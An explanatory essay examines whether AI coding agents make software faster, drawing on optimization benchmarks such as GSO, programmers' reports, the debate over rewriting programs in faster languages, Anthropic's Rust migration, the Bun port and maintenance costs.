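Shetty and colleagues had seen the same thing in GSO and called it laziness. Given a budget of 200 steps or more, agents stopped before the hundredth in 75% of runs. In over 60% of the failed attempts, the agent changed no more than 15% as many lines as the human had. This counts against Cantrill's view that work takes a model no effort, because such a model ought to keep looking for the real cause. These agents investigated too little when fixing code, though they wrote too much of it when building something.

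Coding agents had particular trouble with low-level code. With ten attempts at each task, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 21% of the GSO tasks that needed only Python and on 4% of the rest. Shetty and colleagues describe a case in which an agent tried to speed up a NumPy operation written in C by overriding it with a Python replacement. In another case, an agent wrote vector instructions for an image library, but they read memory past the edge of the image and crashed the program.

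Even when the researchers gave o4-mini descriptions of the expert's strategy, including which files to change, its success rate on a single attempt was only 5.7%. When Hume gave Claude Opus 4.5 a hint about the achievable cycle count in Anthropic's hiring test, the model worked out the missing trick itself. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the results suggest that the obstacle quickly moved from carrying out an optimization to knowing that one exists.

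Some of the successes were already impressive. The Pillow image library used to count the frames in a TIFF file by loading them, which took time that grew with the square of the number of frames. O4-mini wrote code that follows the file's internal pointers from one frame to the next and reads almost nothing else. This made the counting about 4.2 times as fast, while the human developer had only added a simple check.

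### How far the newer models have come

GSO provides the best record of progress because Stanford AIMS Lab lists results for 21 models and settings. These are some of the results, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 7% |
| o3 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 40% |
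| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% |

With 102 tasks, each of the higher scores has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the top models is unreliable, but the rise from 4% to over 40% is far larger than that margin. In an update at the end of 2025, when Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach 25%, GSO (2025) attributed the progress to better exploration. Earlier models had patched symptoms or settled on one idea too early, while newer ones considered alternatives and analyzed the algorithm's efficiency before changing anything.

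Extra effort also seems to help. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 33% to 42% at a high effort setting, and GPT-5.4 went from 26% at high effort to 35% at extra-high. Either difference could be due to chance, though both scores rose. Weaker models gained much more from separate attempts than from longer ones. In the original experiments, o4-mini solved 9% of the tasks with eight attempts of 50 steps each, and 2% with a single attempt of 400 steps. This fits Luu's idea that a team can choose how fast its software is by deciding how much agent time to buy, provided it can tell which attempt worked.

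The list stops at Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so 44% is probably a minimum for what agents can do now.

These scores also compare agents with people who know NumPy or pandas well, on problems those people considered worth solving. Few companies have anyone that skilled working on ordinary software such as their invoicing system.

### Reports from people who tried it

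Outside benchmarks, agents already submit speedups to public projects. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared their performance-related pull requests with human ones. Maintainers merged 57% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the humans'. Both groups' changes affected maintainability about equally, although a few of the agents' changes added a lot of complexity. The median time to merge was 2.65 hours for the human changes and under two minutes for the agents', which is probably too short to check that a change makes anything faster.

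Several programmers who discussed Luu's essay online described their own attempts. People with a good story are more likely to tell it, but these anecdotes include details that a benchmark score doesn't.

One programmer had a piece of Java code that took about 350 milliseconds to run and that mattered to whether the business would work. The programmer's knowledge of Java profiling was years out of date. An agent picked the profiler, built a benchmark to compare algorithms, and cut the time to about 60 milliseconds in a couple of hours. The programmer estimated that doing it by hand would have taken a week and gained much less, but would have thought of about half of the optimizations anyway.

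This is close to the case Luu's thesis is about, except that the programmer knew which code was slow and what a plausible answer looked like. Another commenter, who has 20 years of experience and is building a Java regex engine, finds the agent better than he is at using a profiler. He still has to stop it from shipping optimizations that are too narrow, and he relies on a very large test suite to catch wrong matches.

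A friend of the developer who wrote diamond-types, a fast library for merging edits when several people work on the same document, asked ChatGPT to write a competing library. ChatGPT optimized it by studying the best existing ones. The friend then announced that it was faster than diamond-types, but he had timed it against a WebAssembly build of diamond-types that was compiled for small size and ran inside a virtual machine. The new library was significantly slower than the native version of diamond-types.

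The friend had run the wrong version of the competing library by mistake. Nobody had cheated, and no agent had changed the timing code. Giving Anthropic's Fable the better library's source code didn't close the gap either, and the model didn't seem to understand why the original design worked. The author had more success asking Fable for a program that stores data in a compact binary format. Optimization improved the first version, and letting Fable study existing libraries improved it much further, until it was nearly as fast as they were.

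A heavy user of agents with the programming language Zig was more sceptical about code that an agent designs from scratch. In their experience, agents lay out data in memory poorly, and fixing this after a few days of unsupervised work takes a few more days. Others replied that current models can write and test a hundred assembly versions of a small routine faster than any person. Both could be right, since a small routine has a clear target, unlike the overall design of a compiler.

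### Neglected code and tuned code

The diamond-types author concluded that agents help the 95% of software that is slow but do little for the 5% that is already fast. Most of the evidence fits that conclusion. The agent made the Java code, which had presumably never had much attention, nearly six times as fast. After more than a month of work by GPT-5.6 Sol, FRE was still slower than the Rust crate when Luu last checked.

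In SWE-fficiency, agents matched the experts on tasks where the expert's speedup was small, but fell behind on long workloads and large speedups. This seems to contradict the idea that neglected code is easy to speed up, because agents should then do best where the most speed is available.

The likely explanation is that thousands of people have already profiled NumPy and pandas, so any twentyfold speedup that remains usually requires understanding how several layers of the code fit together. In an ordinary web application, the same speedup may require only adding a missing database index. Difficulty therefore depends less on the size of the possible gain than on whether the cause is familiar and whether a profile leads straight to it.

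A clear target matters at least as much. In every benchmark here, a person had already found something slow and written a fair way to time it. Ma and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the workloads, and gave it the expert's patch. In 47% of cases, its workload showed no significant speedup from a patch known to produce one. That model is old now, but the finding agrees with Luu's August 2026 footnote that models still can't be trusted with benchmarking and experimental design.

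Newer models are better at speeding up existing code. In May 2025, agents could almost never match an expert's speedups in a mature library. Within a few model generations, an agent could match or nearly match the expert on two tasks in five. The code that models write without being asked for speed shows no such trend. This may be because training that rewards programs for passing tests does little to reward speed. A developer who accepts the first working version can therefore get slow code from a model that could have sped it up if asked.

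## Does rewriting a program in a faster language make it fast?

The tweet Luu was answering predicted that AI would rewrite everything in optimized assembly. A milder version caught on in 2026, in which an agent translates a program from a slow language into a fast one. By October, Goedecke was complaining that everyone was asking their agents for rewrites in Rust, C or assembly.

Languages differ enormously in speed. C, Rust and Zig programs compile to machine code, while Python and Ruby normally rely on an interpreter, which does a lot of bookkeeping as the program runs. Goedecke accepts that C can be fifty times as fast as Python. An agent may be able to translate a slow Python program into C in a few days, but most programs would speed up by far less than that.

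### The hope for mass rewrites

The most dramatic figures come from the opening keynote at Rails World in September 2026 by David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Rails. According to *DHH, AI, and the Future of Rails* (Tagwerker, 2026), Hansson said that his company, 37signals, was rebuilding its email service HEY as native apps and rewriting the server code in Rust. He said that the Rust code needs 99% less CPU and 95% less memory.

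Norman notes in *What About Rails?* that Hansson has changed his stance on both native apps and Rust. Hansson nevertheless told the audience that he hates Rust and is happy never to look at the code. An unofficial Japanese summary of the talk, komagata's *Rails World 2026 DHHキーノートの日本語要約* (2026), adds that he sees not knowing Rust as an advantage, because it keeps him from meddling in the implementation and lets him judge the result from outside. He also suggested, as a rough estimate, that a single Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, might handle HEY's peak load.

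Ronacher had described the same pattern a month earlier. An agent can write in a language its user doesn't know, so people now choose languages more by reputation and increasingly pick "hard languages". His examples include a Cloudflare service with a Git engine in pure Zig, compiled to about 100 KB of WebAssembly, and a coding agent in Zig that Vercel advertises as small and fast. He attributes the trend partly to more talk about wanting fast software, and partly to claims that models are exceptionally good at optimizing code without breaking it.

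People who work on these languages and tools are also optimistic. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, calls the language a "really good fit" for work with agents in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (Matsakis, 2026). In *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, Anthropic argues that moving to another language could always have made systems smaller, faster and safer, but nobody wanted to pay for it.

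The HEY figures are weak evidence for the benefit of switching languages, because the backend's job changed too. According to Spinach Forest's *Link* (2026), a Japanese blog post on the keynote, the backend shrank once native apps had replaced the old front end, and 37signals then rewrote what was left in Rust. To cut CPU use by 99%, the new backend would have to do half as much work as the old one if Rust were fifty times as efficient as Ruby, or a tenth as much if Rust were ten times as efficient. The figures are also early, since 37signals was still rebuilding HEY when Hansson spoke.

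### Which part does a rewrite speed up?

Goedecke's main objection is that most programs are I/O-bound. They spend most of their time waiting for a disk, a database or another computer, whereas CPU-bound programs spend most of it computing. His usual example is a website that mainly stores and retrieves records. If database queries take up half the time of each request, a rewrite can speed up only the other half, so requests can become at most twice as fast.

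Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, turns this into a formula. Let p be the share of the running time that goes on the code being rewritten, and s the factor by which that code gets faster. A request that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the part that hasn't changed and p/s for the rest. So

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of time in the rewritten code (p) | Speedup if the code gets 3 times as fast | Speedup if it gets 50 times as fast | Limit, however fast it gets |
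|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 34 | 100 |

Goedecke expects his example website to get only about 1.5 times as fast in practice, which would mean its code gets about 3 times as fast, not 50. That is a reasonable guess for a program that already leaves some of its heavy computation to faster languages, as many Python and Ruby programs do. A wiki, for example, usually converts its stored text into web pages by calling a library written in a fast language. Python is a competitive choice for machine learning because its libraries pass the arithmetic to optimized C code. If a Python program spends 80% of its time multiplying matrices on a graphics chip, p is at most 0.2, and no rewrite of the Python can make the program more than 1.25 times as fast.

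Goedecke also gives an example close to what the tweet predicted. The company Actual Computer used assembly to rewrite tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens for a language model. The speedup was significant, but tokenization takes only a small part of the time a model needs to produce an answer. If it takes 1% of that time, even an infinitely fast tokenizer would shorten the total by only 1%.

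### Five milliseconds out of five hundred

Most comments on the forum Lobsters were critical. Many of the critics denied that ordinary websites are I/O-bound, arguing that a database query takes about 5 milliseconds while a response takes about 500. With those numbers, p is 0.99. If the remaining 495 milliseconds of code ran fifty times as fast, the response would take about 15 milliseconds, which is 34 times as fast. Goedecke's numbers give a speedup of only 2 under the same law, with the code also running fifty times as fast.

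Goedecke replied that this is an empirical question and that he based his view on thousands of flamegraphs of Ruby programs, which chart where a running program spends its time. A request commonly makes tens or hundreds of queries, or depends on large queries and internal calls that take much longer than 5 milliseconds. He added that he had profiled programs at only a couple of companies, so others might differ.

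The two sides may agree about how long a query takes. Fifty queries of 5 milliseconds each take 250 milliseconds, half of a 500-millisecond response. A page that lists 49 orders will make fifty queries if it fetches the list and then looks up each order's customer separately. Programmers call this an N+1 problem, and it is easy to create by accident.

The same example also shows what each remedy would achieve. Here are the response times if the code takes the other 250 milliseconds and a single combined query takes 5:

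| Change | Time in queries | Time in code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 ms | 250 ms | 500 ms |
| Code runs 50 times as fast | 250 ms | 5 ms | 255 ms |
| One query replaces the fifty | 5 ms | 250 ms | 255 ms |
| Both | 5 ms | 5 ms | 10 ms |

Either change alone makes the page about twice as fast, and both together make it fifty times as fast. The calculation overstates both gains, since the combined query has more work to do and few real rewrites make code fifty times as fast. But combining the queries might take only a few lines of code, while a rewrite changes the whole program, so it makes sense to combine the queries first and then see whether the remaining 255 milliseconds is still too slow. If it is, the case for a faster language is much stronger, because nearly all of that time is now spent in the code.

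The top commenter on Lobsters objected that many programs really are CPU-bound, including browser layout engines, 3D renderers, word processors and neural networks. Goedecke agreed about the examples but guessed that such programs are only about 5% as numerous as websites that store and retrieve records. Counting programs understates their importance, because many people spend hours a day in a browser or word processor. Goedecke's conclusion still holds because the major browsers and renderers are already mostly written in C++ or other fast languages. A rewrite in a faster language helps a lot only when a program is both CPU-bound and slow because of its current language.

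Goedecke says that programs like that are often unimportant, because if they mattered, somebody would have optimized them before AI made it easy. This is the weakest step in his argument. Luu's main argument is that people who could optimize programs were scarce and expensive, so important programs went unoptimized. Goedecke himself says that most software is far slower than it could be. One of the busiest programs in the AI industry, the service through which customers reach Claude, had Python in its main request path until 2026.

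### Doing less work

Goedecke thinks most of the possible speedup will come from redesigning programs, with or without AI. Nearly all the big speedups in his career came from making the program do less work, or making the user wait for less of that work. The changes below are his, but the timings are invented.

| Change | Example | Wait before | Wait after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache a slow operation | An exchange rate from an outside service, reused 99 times out of 100 | 200 ms | 2 ms on average |
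| Move work out of the request | Sending a confirmation email | 300 ms | almost none |
| Do things in parallel | Three independent calls of 200 ms | 600 ms | 200 ms |
| Skip unnecessary work | Loading details for the 20 items on screen, and not for all 1,000, at 0.5 ms each | 500 ms | 10 ms |

He also lists replacing many queries with one, and replacing a slow query with a fast one. None of these changes depends on the programming language. They can cause problems, though, since a cached exchange rate may be out of date and a background email may fail after the customer has left. Benchmarks don't measure whether such problems are acceptable, so somebody has to decide.

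Goedecke argues that a slow, high-level language can even help with this work, because it is easier to see what the program is doing. He would have much more trouble noticing an N+1 query in a web server written in assembly. That is true of a person reading the code, but it matters less for an agent with access to the database's log, where fifty nearly identical queries look the same whatever language the server is written in.

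He takes his best example from Bryan Cantrill, the engineer who later argued that language models lack laziness. In 2018, long before coding agents, Cantrill tried to rewrite a carefully optimized C program in Rust. The C design shared memory in ways that Rust's compiler would not accept, so he wrote the Rust version in the simplest way instead of copying the design. He expected it to be at least 20% slower than the C version, but it was 30% faster.

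The Rust version was faster mainly because it used a different data structure. Cantrill's C program kept its data in a binary search tree, where each node holds one item and leads to at most two other nodes. Finding one item among a million takes about 20 steps, and at each step the processor may have to wait for data from a different part of memory. The Rust version used a B-tree from Rust's standard library, which stores several items side by side in each node. With ten items per node, the same search takes about six steps, and the processor can fetch neighbouring items together. B-trees can also be written in C, so an expert in fast C could have made the same improvement without switching languages.

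Goedecke takes this as proof that design matters more than language, and it mostly is. But Cantrill got the better design because he changed languages. Rust had a good B-tree ready to use, while in C he would have had to write one or find one. Some Lobsters commenters made a similar point, that a language comes with an ecosystem. A programmer in a hurry uses whatever the language makes easy, and an AI agent will do the same unless someone tells it to look further.

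In a more recent case, Willison had Claude Code build an extension for the SQLite database in both C and Rust. Unexpectedly, the Rust version was faster. The difference came from a single function that converts text into a decimal number, which was twice as fast in Rust as the standard one in C. Willison asked for a better C function, and the model wrote one using a known shortcut called Clinger's fast path.

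| Cost per row (lower is better) | First C version | Second C version | Rust, with two different libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers only | 25 ns | 16 ns | 36 and 32 ns |
| Decimals only | 106 ns | 18 ns | 55 and 47 ns |
| Mixed data | 67 ns | 19 ns | 46 and 41 ns |

The first C version was already faster than the Rust version on whole numbers, so C was not the slower language. Someone who looked only at the row for mixed data would have concluded that rewriting this program in Rust makes it about 1.5 times as fast, but replacing one function made it 3.5 times as fast. The experiment took only a couple of prompts, and the second depended on knowing where the program was spending its time.

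### Anthropic's move from Python to Rust

Most success stories about rewriting programs in faster languages are about lower costs for the company rather than faster responses for users. While a web server waits for a database, its processor can work on other people's requests. A company that cuts the computation per request therefore needs fewer machines, even when each user waits almost as long as before.

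LiteLLM's developers moved their gateway, which passes requests on to more than 100 providers of language models, from Python to Rust. By their own measurements, it went from 453 to 6,782 requests per second, about 15 times as many, and used an eleventh of the memory. Handling 10,000 requests per second would need two copies of the program instead of 23. The delay that the gateway adds to each request fell 150-fold, from about 7.5 milliseconds to 0.05, but if the language model takes two seconds to answer, this shortens the user's wait by less than 0.4%.

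Anthropic's Messages API, through which customers and the company's own apps reach Claude, is a much bigger case. In *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), Anthropic says it left Python because traffic grew roughly 1,800 times between early 2024 and the autumn of 2026, and Rust would use far less CPU per request. The migration cut CPU use per request by about 70%, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). Traffic doubled about every three months on average between those dates, and at that rate a saving of this size makes up for five months of growth.

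Customers may notice much less of a difference than the 70% cut in work suggests. If the API took up a tenth of the wait before an answer begins to appear, and that tenth also shrank by 70%, then by Amdahl's law the whole wait would be only 7% shorter. A faster API wouldn't shorten the rest, such as the time the model takes to process the prompt.

Claude wrote a first version of the main request path in about a week, but making it fit for customers took months. Anthropic explains the delay by contrasting the job with a sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check. A live service can be easy to rewrite and hard to check, because customers come to rely on odd details of the old program's behavior, many of which appear in no test or specification. If the migrated program corrects one of these details, it will break some customer's software.

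A new program can score well on tests and still have this problem, because a test usually checks one behaviour, while a real request depends on many. If a request depends on 50 independent behaviours and the new program has a 98% chance of reproducing each one, its whole output would match the old program's only about 36% of the time.

Anthropic checked the new API against the old one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. The same check would have suited Luu's regex engine. Anyone replacing a working system can use it, and it is much stronger than a test suite, but it needs real traffic and people who can judge which differences matter. Anthropic has an interest in promoting Claude's abilities, but its details about verification make the job look harder than a headline about a one-week rewrite would.

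### Bun, where the design stayed the same

The port of Bun comes closer to changing only the language. Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the original in Zig and describes the port in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Fable 5 model for much of the port.

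Sumner was tired of worrying about crashes and memory leaks, and wasn't trying to make Bun faster. In Zig, the programmer has to make sure the program releases each piece of memory exactly once. Releasing it twice or using it after release can crash the program, and forgetting to release it causes a leak. Safe Rust turns the first two mistakes into compiler errors and does most of the releasing automatically. That also suits agents, since they see compiler errors at once, while a crash might not turn up until a customer reports it.

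Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to port it by hand. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, tried the procedure on three files, and then ran it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated the code and at least two others checked it for mistakes. The reviewing agents saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong. The port took 11 days. Willison (2026) calls it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

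The compiler didn't catch every bug. One review agent found Rust code that compiled even though it gave a library the address of some memory and then released the memory while the library was still using it. Sumner could trust the result mainly because of Bun's test suite, which has about a million assertions and is written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged against both versions. The test suite is why Bun took 11 days and the Messages API took months, although Bun is also a very large program.

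The port kept Bun's architecture by design, and devtake, a blog that covered the merge, reports that the data structures also stayed the same. Sumner aimed to keep performance the same too. The program file became 3 to 8 MB smaller, and the port fixed several old memory leaks. Prisma, a database company, chose the Rust version to run its customers' apps because of test results, after having trouble with memory leaks and with database connections that failed to recover when a virtual machine paused and resumed.

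Bun's port from Zig to Rust illustrates that a faithful translation keeps the old design. A website that makes fifty queries per page will still make fifty after an agent translates it line by line into Rust. The pgrust developers got their largest gains over Postgres by changing how the database executes queries, which a faithful port would have left unchanged. Zig and Rust both compile to fast machine code, so there was no reason to expect a large speedup from Bun's port, and it isn't evidence about how much a program would gain by moving from Python to a faster language.

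### How much of Luu's claim depends on rewriting

Very little of the speedup Luu describes comes from rewriting programs in a faster language. His fixes at his job and on his own site made pages lighter or quicker to load, and his Azul program got its speed from extra cores and many small optimizations.

So Goedecke's argument is a good answer to the tweet but barely weakens Luu's thesis. Goedecke even ends with advice that Luu could have written, suggesting that programmers have an agent profile the program, find the slow parts and propose ways to redesign them. He would rewrite a part in a faster language only if it was CPU-bound and couldn't be made to do less work.

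Anthropic followed roughly that advice on the claude.ai website and desktop app in August 2026, the month of Luu's essay. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes what an internal model, comparable to Opus 5.5, did with the app's code. The agents first identified the four things users did most, such as opening the app and sending a message, and the team set up thirteen measurements of them. Some of the results follow, each given at the 75th percentile, meaning that three-quarters of cases took that long or less.

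| What the user waits for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claude.ai in a browser | 3,085 ms | 550 ms |
| Opening the desktop app | 6,310 ms | 3,328 ms |
| Starting a chat on the web | 416 ms | 273 ms |
| Loading a conversation on the web | 1,557 ms | 646 ms |

The headline speedup of about 3 times is the geometric mean of all thirteen. Sending a message in a Cowork session became 19 times as fast, and without it the mean would be 2.7. The measurements come from real users' devices, so they don't depend on a benchmark that an agent could have overfitted to.

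None of the changes Wang and colleagues list involves a new language. The page now includes a simple text box from the start, so users can type while the rest of the program loads. The app begins fetching a conversation when the pointer passes over its title, and it redraws the sidebar 90% less often. The desktop version stores compiled code instead of recompiling it at every launch. Goedecke would recognize nearly all of these changes as caching, doing work earlier, or not doing it at all.

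The engineers also replaced some timings with counts that barely vary from run to run, such as the number of instructions executed or page redraws, so that agents could test ideas overnight. This deals with the noise that spoils small measurements, but fewer instructions don't always mean a shorter wait, so the team also watched the figures from real users.

The team merged more than 3,000 changes in the sprint without a rollback or an incident that customers noticed. People approved every change, but at over 200 a day they can't have studied each one for long. Because the changes were separate, the team could have reversed a bad one without losing the others. A team rewriting a program doesn't have that option until most of the new version works. The new version has to reproduce everything the old program did, including the parts that were never slow, and someone has to verify all of it.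 A 70% cut in CPU use justifies that work for a company with Anthropic's traffic, but a company whose website runs on two servers would do better to count its database queries.

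## If speed has become cheap, why would software stay slow?

Anthropic's engineers made claude.ai about 3 times as fast in two weeks, but they had their employer's models, time set aside for the job and timings from customers' devices. Few teams have all of that. Varun Gandhi raised this kind of objection within days of Luu's essay, in *There continue to be reasons for software to be slow*.

In Norman's summary of the reply, Gandhi disputes the inference that people will now do work that once took too much effort, since language models have made it far easier. Gandhi grants that this holds for experts like Luu working on their own projects, but thinks such cases are rare. Nobody has to approve Luu's modified ripgrep, and if it misses a match, only Luu suffers. An employee who speeds up a payroll system has to persuade others that the new version is safe, and fix it if it isn't.

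Gandhi's main point is that writing the code was never the dominant cost. Someone also has to ship the change, maintain it and make sure that it doesn't break anything else. Amdahl's law works for costs as well as for running times. If writing makes up a share w of the total cost and becomes n times cheaper, the total falls to

(1 − w) + w/n

of what it was. With n = 1,000, the total falls to about 10% if writing used to be 90% of the cost, but only to about 70% if it used to be 30%. Luu's factor of a thousand therefore matters much less than w, and w varies a lot. Norman counts design and debugging as part of writing. On that definition, w must have been high for the just-in-time compilers that Malis has in mind, since hardly anyone could write one. It is much lower for shrinking the images on a shop's home page, where the change takes minutes and the approval may take a week.

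The blogger apenwarr similarly argues that most of the time needed to get anything done is spent waiting, and that "you can't overcome latency with brute force". But waiting is less of an obstacle than cost, because a speedup that sits in a queue for two weeks takes up nobody's time in the meantime, and users still get it in the end.

Norman extends Gandhi's argument to Hansson's plan to rebuild HEY. Hansson is an expert working on his own product at a company he controls, with no manager to squeeze the budget, so cheap code should work there if it works anywhere. Norman objects to Hansson generalizing from this case to "virtually all programmers, virtually all companies, by December" when the new HEY was a week old and not yet in production.

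Norman also argues that being able to do more work doesn't change which work people care about. José Valim, the creator of the programming language Elixir, had wondered why someone with such powerful tools couldn't think of a way to make his own stack ten times better. Norman answers that Hansson built what he wanted for himself, including a calculator, a video editor and another version of Linux, and none of it needed Rails to improve.

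### Bun's fork of the Zig compiler

Gandhi's example comes from Bun, before its port to Rust. In April 2026, Bun's developers announced that their fork (a separately maintained copy) of the Zig compiler built Bun four times as fast as before. To speed it up, they made it run semantic analysis, the stage that works out types and checks that the code makes sense, on several threads. They also made it split the program into parts that LLVM, a widely used toolkit for generating machine code, could process in parallel.

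The speedup stayed in the fork, and people give different reasons why. Willison quotes Bun's developers as saying they had no plans to offer the changes to Zig, because Zig bans contributions written by language models. According to Norman, Gandhi says that nobody wants a non-deterministic compiler. In the forum thread *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, a core Zig contributor writes that AI is irrelevant here and gives technical reasons, which largely support Gandhi's explanation.

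In older versions of Zig, whether a program compiled could depend on the order in which the compiler analyzed its parts. With a single thread the order was always the same, so the problem stayed hidden. With several threads the order varies, so the same code might compile on one attempt and fail on the next. Zig changed some of its rules in version 0.16.0 to deal with this, but Bun's fork didn't include those changes or solve the problem another way. The contributor says serious developers won't accept a compiler that fails at random 30% of the time, but gives no source for that figure.

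The contributor also thinks the fork sped up the wrong thing. It took 20 seconds to build Bun, which the post calls far too long to wait after every edit, and LLVM's own speed leaves little room for improvement. Zig's developers had instead worked on a code generator of their own and on incremental compilation, which recompiles only what an edit affects. These are the contributor's timings for building the Zig compiler itself:

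| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Full build with LLVM | 2 minutes |
| Full build with Zig's own code generator | 31 seconds |
| Rebuild after a small edit, with incremental compilation | 0.17 to 0.37 seconds |

The contributor has a stake in the argument, and Zig's generator for Arm processors wasn't yet stable. But a later project, *Buz*, gives some support. It uses the current Zig compiler to build the last version of Bun before the Rust port. Buz is nowhere near ready for production, but its developer reports that after minor patches, incremental builds take less than a second, compared with 20 seconds for the fork.

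The example supports Gandhi on one point. A speedup that suits one company, which knows about the random failures and can rerun the build, may be no use to a project with thousands of users. Even for Bun, the benefit didn't last long, because by mid-May the project was moving to Rust. But the example doesn't show that compilers will stay slow, because Zig's developers, who refuse code from language models, had already released a bigger speedup than Bun's. That speedup took a long redesign of the language and the compiler, which a quick patch can't replace.

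Zig's ban illustrates another obstacle to faster software that agents don't reduce. According to Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, whose explanation Willison relays, Zig's maintainers review outsiders' changes largely to train new contributors, and even a perfect change trains nobody if a model wrote it. Maintainers who think this way will reject a correct model-written speedup, even though it took them no work to write.

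### The cost of keeping the code

In the essay *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, which Willison quoted on 11 May 2026, the consultant James Shore estimates how quickly maintenance would cancel the gains from faster coding. He assumes that each month of writing code requires ten days of upkeep in the following year and five days in every year after that. A team that spent a year only writing code would then need to spend about ten days a month on upkeep, nearly half its working time.

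| Upkeep per month of code written | Months until less than half the team's time goes on new work |
|---|---|
| Half of Shore's estimate | 68 |
| Shore's estimate | 31 |
| Double Shore's estimate | 10 |

Now suppose the team starts using an agent. If the team produces y times as much code as before, and each piece needs m times as much upkeep, new code adds to the team's upkeep y × m times as fast. With an agent that doubles output and leaves upkeep per piece unchanged, that is twice as fast. In Shore's model, a team that adopts such an agent after three years loses the whole gain within 19 months. If upkeep per piece doubles too, new code adds upkeep four times as fast, and the gain is gone in five months. To avoid this, an agent that doubles output has to halve the upkeep of each piece. Giving up the agent doesn't help much, because the code it wrote still needs maintaining.

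Shore picked these figures for illustration, and says that the specific numbers don't matter for the overall point. A more important assumption is that the agent speeds up writing but not maintenance. If it makes upkeep a times as fast, the burden grows in proportion to

y × m / a

and an agent that doubles both the amount of code and the speed of maintaining it leaves the burden where it was. Shore mentions this possibility in a postscript. One programmer, who works on a set of projects going back decades, says that agents have reduced maintenance there by removing old dependencies and making faults in production much easier to diagnose. That is one person's experience, but old code with poor documentation is where you would expect an agent's ability to read quickly to help most.

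Shore's argument also applies to some optimizations much more than others. Replacing fifty database queries with one may leave a program shorter than it was. Caching adds a little upkeep, since somebody has to make sure old data doesn't stay around too long. A custom compiler adds thousands of lines that few people on the team will understand. The fixes that take the least work to write often take the least work to maintain, which supports Luu's modest claim about decent performance more than it supports his more ambitious examples.

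Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter service Buttondown, accepts Shore's diagnosis but not the pessimism about current tools. In *Just aim the cannon correctly*, on the blog applied cartography, he suggests giving every routine task a difficulty score and having agents lower it. His score for proposing a code change adds one point for every ten seconds of waiting for tests, one for each click, five for each switch to another tool and ten for each manual check. Cutting the test run from ten minutes to two therefore lowers the score by 48 points, more than removing four manual checks would. Duke says most of his work with language models in 2026 has gone into such improvements, and the return has been outsized.

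Duke sees the failures in teams that use agents only to add things. People thought hard about whether they wanted a feature when it took a week to build, but when it takes an afternoon they keep saying yes, and the agent encourages them. He has tried several times to talk an agent out of building something, and found it harder than talking one into it.

A systems researcher goes further in *Slow Software*, published in July 2026 on the site of SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems research. "Slow" here means slow to develop. The researcher has spent a decade building systems in which nanoseconds count and has no objection to fast programs, but worries about infrastructure that many other programs depend on. Such systems used to take a long time to change because of the hardware, the difficulty of installing updates and the labour of low-level programming. The more software relied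 on a system, the more effort a change took. Cloud computing and AI have removed most of these obstacles, so people can now change a storage system as casually as a web page.

The researcher's example is close to what an optimizing agent might do. Programs that run on many machines depend on the storage system's guarantees about when data written by one machine can be read by another. Those guarantees are often complicated and poorly documented. An agent without that information may make a change that violates them, and the programmer can easily miss the error. A common way to speed up a program is to skip a step that looks redundant, but in this kind of system that step may be needed to keep the data consistent.

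*Slow Software* proposes spending more effort on a system the more that depends on it, perhaps with artificial barriers in programmers' tools, though it doesn't say what these would look like. It asserts that severe failures have become more frequent but gives no counts. It supports using AI for quick experiments, such as comparing several caching algorithms without writing each one by hand. Luu's regex experiments would need little extra effort under this proposal, because hardly anyone depends on them. But the systems where a 2% saving is worth the most money, such as large databases and search indexes, are often those where the proposal would have programmers work more slowly.

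### Who gains from a faster program?

Even if making software fast and keeping it fast took little work, a team would still have to choose that work over other changes, and agents have made those easier too. A team that can make 20 changes a month might rank a speedup 60th on its list. If agents let it make 100 changes a month, it would get to the speedup, unless features have become so much easier to build that another 50 now rank above it. Those features may also make the program slower. The speedup's rank depends on how much work it takes relative to features, and making programming easier in general doesn't obviously change that.

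Programmers who discuss slow software online often say that managers will always choose a new feature over saving a few milliseconds, unless the program is unbearably slow. The essay's best evidence against this attitude is the trial of Luu's lighter signup page. Cutting the page from 50 MB to 5 MB seemed to raise revenue by about 0.5%, which would be worth $50,000 a year if sales through that page were $10 million a year.

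A developer could easily fail to notice that the page was a problem. These are the download times, ignoring compression and other delays:

| Connection (megabits per second) | 50 MB page | 5 MB page |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, as in a good office | 0.4 s | 0.04 s |
| 50 | 8 s | 0.8 s |
| 10 | 40 s | 4 s |

Distance has the same effect. If a page makes six requests one after another, and each takes 20 milliseconds round trip to a nearby server, the user waits 0.12 seconds. For a user on another continent, where each request takes 300 milliseconds, the wait is 1.8 seconds. An agent can simulate a slow phone on a distant network, but somebody has to think to ask for it.

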